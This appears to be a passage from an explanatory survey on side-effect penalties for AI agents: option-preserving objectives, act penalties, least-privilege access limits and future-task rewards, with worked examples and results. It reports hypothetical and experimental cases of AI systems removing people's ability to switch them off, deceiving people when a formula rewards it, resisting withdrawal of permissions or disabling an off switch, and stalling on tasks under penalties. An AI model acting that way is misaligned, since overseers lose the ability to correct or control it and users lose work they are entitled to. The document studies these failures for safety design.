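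So a robot that values people's options may remove their option to get rid of it. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this is undesirable, because the robot does it only when doing so increases human power overall. But that judgment relies on the robot's own estimate of how helpful it is, and people might want to press the button because they reject that estimate.

They also derive more appealing behaviors. The robot would make binding promises about what its buttons do, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. It would usually divide resources equally, and it would ask for confirmation before carrying out a command. For a fairly patient person who makes mistakes 10 percent of the time, it asks twice under the 2025 version and once under the 2026 version, which discounts the delay differently.

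The objective doesn't limit the robot's own power, as the 2016 penalty was meant to. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that opens a series of boxes of switches, where people can read the labels on fewer than half of them. The robot hands over the readable switches and keeps the rest, because handing over the unreadable ones would only delay the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than people do. A designer could restore a level penalty on the robot's options, but the robot would then have a reason to destroy the leftover switches, including any that people might later learn to read.

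Heitzig and Potham derived most of these behaviors from small mathematical models. Their only experiment trained a robot in a gridworld with one person behind a locked door. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go. Because only one person was present, the experiment couldn't test how the robot would trade one person's options against another's.

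They call for independent attempts to make the approach fail and identify several weak points. The robot could learn a convenient but false model of how people behave. It might deceive people about one another if false beliefs led them to cooperate. In one example, two people each reach their goal three quarters of the time if both wrongly expect the other not to cooperate. With correct beliefs, one always succeeds and the other only a third of the time, so the formula favors the deception. In a large population, somebody would also have to decide who counts as a person.

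The choice of measure can bring back the incentive to destroy useful things. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' earlier example, an assistant that maximized a person's empowerment would give that person the seven useless switches and block all four of their goals. Measuring goals directly avoids that, but Heitzig and his coauthors don't claim that any of their measures is a safe objective by itself. They note that an agent maximizing goal attainment can manipulate which goals count.

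A designer can make a similar mistake without any manipulation. Heitzig and Potham require every possible state to satisfy at least one goal on the list. A list with only two goals, a clear doorway and a blocked one, meets this requirement. But neither goal mentions the vase, so if the robot smashes the vase to clear the doorway, the owner's loss doesn't count.

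## Charging for acts, limiting access, or paying for future tasks

A designer who wants to keep the vase whole could penalize the robot for specified acts, withhold access to certain things, or reward it for leaving future tasks achievable, rather than penalize it for its options. None of these alternatives gives the robot a reason to break a vase it has no use for, but they differ in how they apply to the bucket of water.

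### Fines for specified acts

Under an act penalty of 5 points for breaking the vase, the robot loses nothing by leaving the vase within reach. A clumsy robot may still benefit from keeping it farther away. If the robot has a 1 percent chance at each step of knocking the vase over by accident, and γ is 0.95, its expected penalty is about 0.8 points. It would give up to 0.8 points to lock the vase in a cabinet, but it wouldn't break the vase to end the risk, because it would then incur the full 5-point penalty immediately.

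Whether the robot brings the bucket inside depends on which act the designer penalizes. If the penalty is for flooding the electronics, a robot that is sure it won't spill anything has no reason to leave the water outside. If the penalty is for carrying water through the door, the robot leaves the bucket in the corridor. A robot already inside with a full bucket can't avoid further penalties by pouring the water out, whereas under a level penalty it could. But the designer has to think of the water in advance.

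In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) used act penalties to train language models. They had in mind agents that phone banks and other companies on a customer's behalf. Such an agent might settle a dispute faster by calling outside business hours or skipping an authentication step, so rewarding only results can teach it to break the rules. During training, a program checks each action against written rules. It subtracts points for an action that breaks a rule and adds points for one that a rule requires, such as reading a file before changing it. The model earns a separate reward for finishing the task.

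The penalties also help when the model keeps failing. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward for results, but the penalties can still distinguish them if some broke more rules than others.

Li and Shi advise designers to "penalize commission, never omission." If a designer penalizes unproductive steps, for example, an agent can avoid the penalty by taking no steps. A level penalty on options goes against this advice because a robot that stands still next to a vase keeps losing points.

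Li and Shi's most realistic test used TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model solves by running commands on a live computer system. They penalized destructive commands, such as deleting a database, and trained a small model with 4 billion parameters five times. With the penalty, the model averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 when it was rewarded only for results. Its productive commands rose from about 4 per episode to about 13, so it wasn't avoiding violations simply by doing less. It finished 10 percent of tasks with the penalty and 12 percent without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Because the model failed about 90 percent of tasks either way, this test can't show how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's success rate. On simpler simulated tasks in system administration and customer service, models kept a high success rate while breaking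 almost no rules.

A penalty alone can stop a model from attempting its task, a failure Li and Shi call the *inaction trap*. In one experiment, they penalized a larger model for each faulty step in a mathematical proof but did not reward it for finishing. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs, since the easiest way to avoid mistakes was not to try. When they added credit for good steps, one run reached perfect success, but the other two still collapsed.

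The designer still has to write the rules. Li and Shi identified theirs by hand, and some didn't fit the task. In a simulated airline help desk, general rules such as confirming before acting led the model to avoid risky actions altogether. Rules written for the airline, such as not changing a basic-economy booking, prevented this. But they did no better on average than a reward for results, because no rule could specify which of the permitted changes a customer wanted.

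Letting a model judge its own actions didn't remove the need for rules. In another customer-service test, a model's judgments caught every violation that the written rules caught, and only about 6 percent of its flags were wrong. But when trained on those judgments, the model completed no tasks and committed 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 under the written rules. Three general rules were more promising. In a file-editing task, they worked almost as well as the handwritten ones. They relied on labels marking whether each tool reads, changes or checks something, which software tools often have but physical objects such as vases don't.

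### Withholding access

A designer can also take away the robot's access to an object while leaving the object intact. In the workshop with the shared drill, the designer could program the drill not to start for the robot. The twelve people who share it could still use it, and the robot would gain nothing by wrecking it, because its reward doesn't depend on what it is able to do.

Limiting access is standard in computer security. The *principle of least privilege* goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, and a cleaning robot should leave its bucket outside for the same reason.

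Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended denying all access by default and having the designer list what to allow. An act penalty instead permits whatever the designer forgot to penalize. Such an omission may go unnoticed until the damage is done, whereas somebody soon notices a missing permission because the system refuses a legitimate request.

Limiting access is easy with the bucket, because the designer can fit the electronics room with a door that doesn't open for a robot carrying water. The vase is harder if the robot has to pass it to do its job, because no permission can stop an arm from hitting a vase within reach. The designer needs a physical barrier, such as a cabinet that only the owner can unlock. The owner can still take the vase out and put flowers in it.

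The robot loses little when the designer withdraws an option it doesn't plan to use, and a level penalty puts these options most at risk. But if an option would help with its task, the robot has a reason to get around the restriction. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which language models often chose a more privileged tool than they needed, especially after a temporary failure. This suggests that designers shouldn't rely on a model to restrain itself, and most work on agents enforces the limits outside the model. The benchmark isn't evidence that models would break through a restriction, though, because they had permission to use those tools.

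Government advice on AI agents now follows the same principle. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving each agent the minimum privileges for its task and credentials that expire when the job is complete. In one of its examples, an agent that installs software updates has permission to change files anywhere on the system. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", so it installs the patch and deletes the logs. An agent with only the access needed to install the patch couldn't have deleted them.

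The restriction works only if the agent can't lift it. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that to learn whether someone can open a file, one has to check both whether they are on the access list and whether they can change the list, or change who may change it. The 2026 guidance accordingly tells organizations not to let agents modify their own privileges. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent given part of another agent's work shouldn't receive more authority than that part requires.

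Limiting an agent's access makes it less useful. *Authorization Architectures* observes that least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs because agents are valuable for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them broad access from the start. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk tasks and prioritizing risk containment over efficiency. They don't estimate how much efficiency would be lost. *Authorization Architectures* finds no agreed way to evaluate such restrictions, and suggests measuring wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

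Suppose a robot needs to go through a door once in 100 steps on average, and each trip is worth 5 points. With γ at 0.95, access to the door is worth 0.95 points. If the designer locks the door for good, the robot loses all of that value. If a person unlocks it on request, which takes three steps, access is still worth about 0.81 points, minus the value of the person's time.

Act penalties and access limits can also be combined. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes training on 1,500 tasks in which a model loses reward for using more authority than the task needs. The penalty is for using a powerful tool, so the model has no reason to delete one it doesn't use.

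### Rewarding the robot for future tasks

Neither fines nor locks protect an object that nobody thought about. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna and colleagues tried to cover such objects by starting from the reason side effects matter: people may want something else from the same room later. A robot that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it. They therefore add an *auxiliary reward*, an extra reward on top of the one for the current task:

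r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Here F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that task's goal from the current state. Krakovna and colleagues treat every possible state as an equally likely goal, so the designer doesn't have to list vases or anything else. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter. D is 1 in the state where the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

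Apart from D, this is a level penalty on average reachability with the sign reversed. If the average stays at m, the discounted extra rewards add up to β · m no matter how long the job takes.

In the room with three vases, suppose the robot can deliver its box in ten steps by walking through a vase on the fifth, or in twelve steps by going around. If distance doesn't matter, it can reach all 64 states while the vases are whole and only 32 after it breaks one, so m drops from 1 to 1/2. With γ at 0.95, breaking the vase reduces the robot's future-task reward by about 0.39β, while delivering earlier adds about 0.06 points, so the robot goes around if β is above roughly 0.15. Breaking a vase that isn't in its way would reduce its future-task reward without speeding up the delivery.

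Like some change penalties, the future-task reward can lead to interference. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, the robot has a reason to take food away from a person who is eating, because no future task can involve the food once the person has eaten it.

They define an interference incentive by setting the task reward to zero. If the robot can then earn more auxiliary reward than it would by following a default policy such as doing nothing, it has a reason to interfere. Suppose that by default somebody will eat a cake on the next step, and the robot could keep it whole. A robot with a whole cake can still let someone eat it later, but a robot with an empty plate can't bring the cake back. In a two-state example of this kind, Krakovna and colleagues show that the robot has a reason to interfere whenever

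F(whole) > (1 − γ) · F(eaten)

At γ = 0.95, the robot would leave the cake alone only if future tasks were at least 20 times as likely to need it eaten as to need it whole.

### Adding a baseline policy

To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the robot with an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default policy, or *baseline policy*, since the start. Both then try to reach the future task's goal, and the robot earns the reward only when both have reached it. When nothing happens by chance, the robot's score for each task is the lower of the two agents' reachability scores.

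The reference agent can't get the cake back once somebody has eaten it, so the robot earns nothing for tasks that need the cake, whether or not it took the cake away. More generally, the robot can never earn more auxiliary reward than it would by following the baseline policy, so it has no reason to depart from that policy except to do its task. In a deterministic environment, this version gives the robot the same incentives as relative reachability, which penalizes only losses.

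The baseline also changes how the robot treats the bucket. Suppose the next task is equally likely to need a dry room or a flooded one, distance doesn't matter, and the reference agent has no water.

| Situation | Average score without a baseline | Average score with a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No water in the room | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Full bucket in the room | 1 | 1/2 |
| Water spilled | 1/2 | 0 |

Without the baseline, the robot earns extra reward for bringing the bucket in, because it can then achieve either result. The baseline removes that extra reward but adds no penalty, so the robot will still bring the bucket in if that saves a step. Both versions discourage spilling.

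Krakovna and colleagues compared both versions in gridworlds with an agent with no auxiliary reward and one that earned extra reward for being able to return to its starting state. Sushi again tests for interference, and Box tests whether the agent pushes a box into a corner. In this version of Vase, the shortest route goes through a vase. In the two Sokoban rooms, named after a box-pushing puzzle, the agent collects coins and can save time by pushing boxes where it can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode.

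| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Sokoban, 2 boxes | Sokoban, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

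The agent rewarded for being able to return had the same weakness as the unreachability penalty. It lost the whole auxiliary reward once it collected a coin, so pushing boxes afterward didn't reduce its reward any further. The future-task agents could still lose more reward with each box they pushed.

The exact method kept a separate estimate for each state and ran out of memory in the largest room. The neural network could handle that room because it estimated how reachable one state is from another without storing every pair. It cut the side effects there by about two thirds, but it sometimes broke the vase even in the simple Vase room.

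The researchers chose the highest β they tried at which the agent still did its task, which meant full task reward for the exact agents and at least 90 percent for the neural networks. This is encouraging because a designer could follow the same rule without a hidden score that reveals the side effects. For attainable utility preservation (AUP), by contrast, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* finds no principled way to choose the weight.

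The guarantee against interference holds only in worlds where nothing happens by chance. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. The robot should let this happen when it does, and avoid breaking the vase itself the rest of the time. To judge the robot's effect, the designer would have to know what the person was going to do on each occasion. A simulator can replay the same random events, but nobody knows how to do this in a real room.

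Their baseline also runs from the start of the task, which brings back offsetting, so the robot may rescue a vase from the conveyor belt and then put it back. They suggest rewarding the robot in every state where the vase is intact, so that putting the vase back reduces its reward. This works only if the designer can say which results belong to the task.

The reward also protects only what the robot itself can do later. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about both future-task rewards and AUP. The reward wouldn't stop the robot from locking the shared drill away from everyone else.

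### When people reveal the goal later

Krakovna and colleagues assumed that a second task would follow the first. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner and colleagues instead described a single task. People know the correct reward function from the start but reveal it to the agent only after some time. Until then, the agent knows only which reward functions are possible and how likely each one is.

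If there is a fixed chance p at each step that people reveal the goal, the agent does best before then by maximizing

(1 − p) · (average reward now) + p · (average attainable utility from here)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Both averages run over the possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues note that the future-task reward is approximately a special case, in which each possible goal is to reach one particular state.

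Suppose people will eventually tell the robot either to keep a vase whole or to break it up for a mosaic, with equal odds. Once it knows the goal, the robot earns 1 point for every step the vase is in the right condition. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, it can then expect 19.5 points if the vase is still whole and 10 if it is broken, as calculated earlier. If p, the chance at each step that people state the goal, is 1 percent, keeping the vase whole is worth about 1.5 points at the start. If p is 0.1 percent, it is worth only about 0.18 points, so a robot that could gain 1 point by breaking the vase now would do so. The vase is therefore safer when the robot expects to be told the goal soon.

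This formulation gives no reason to keep the bucket outside. If one of the possible goals needs water in the room, having the bucket there increases average attainable utility, so the robot may bring it in just in case. Turner and colleagues warn of a more serious form of this problem, in which an agent trying to stay able to pursue many goals might prevent people from correcting it or move too far away for them to reach. Their model rules this out by assuming that people will reveal the goal whatever the agent does.

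Turner and colleagues used the idea to evaluate AUP in two of the earlier rooms, Options (with the crate) and Damage (with the person). For each of 1,000 random reward functions hidden from the agent, they added what it had earned after ten steps to the most it could still earn. AUP scored higher than an agent with no penalty on 78 percent of the reward functions in Options but only 49 percent in Damage, and they weren't sure why.

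They also tried a reward function that penalized the side effect and another that was its exact opposite. AUP was ahead by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage when the side effect was penalized, and behind by only 2 and 20 when the reward was reversed. It could still do well whichever goal turned out to be correct. This supports keeping options open under uncertainty, but the agent they tested used AUP, not the formula above.

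### Combining a lock with a future-task reward

A designer could use a lock to keep the bucket out and a future-task reward to protect the vase. But a robot rewarded for future tasks has a reason to stop the designer from withdrawing one of its permissions, because it could then do less and would lose reward. A baseline removes this reason, since the reference agent loses the permission too and the robot gains no auxiliary reward by keeping its own. The robot may still resist if its current task needs the permission. Agents did this under a similar penalty that counted only losses, which let them disable an off switch. The designer would therefore have to put the lock where the robot can't change it.
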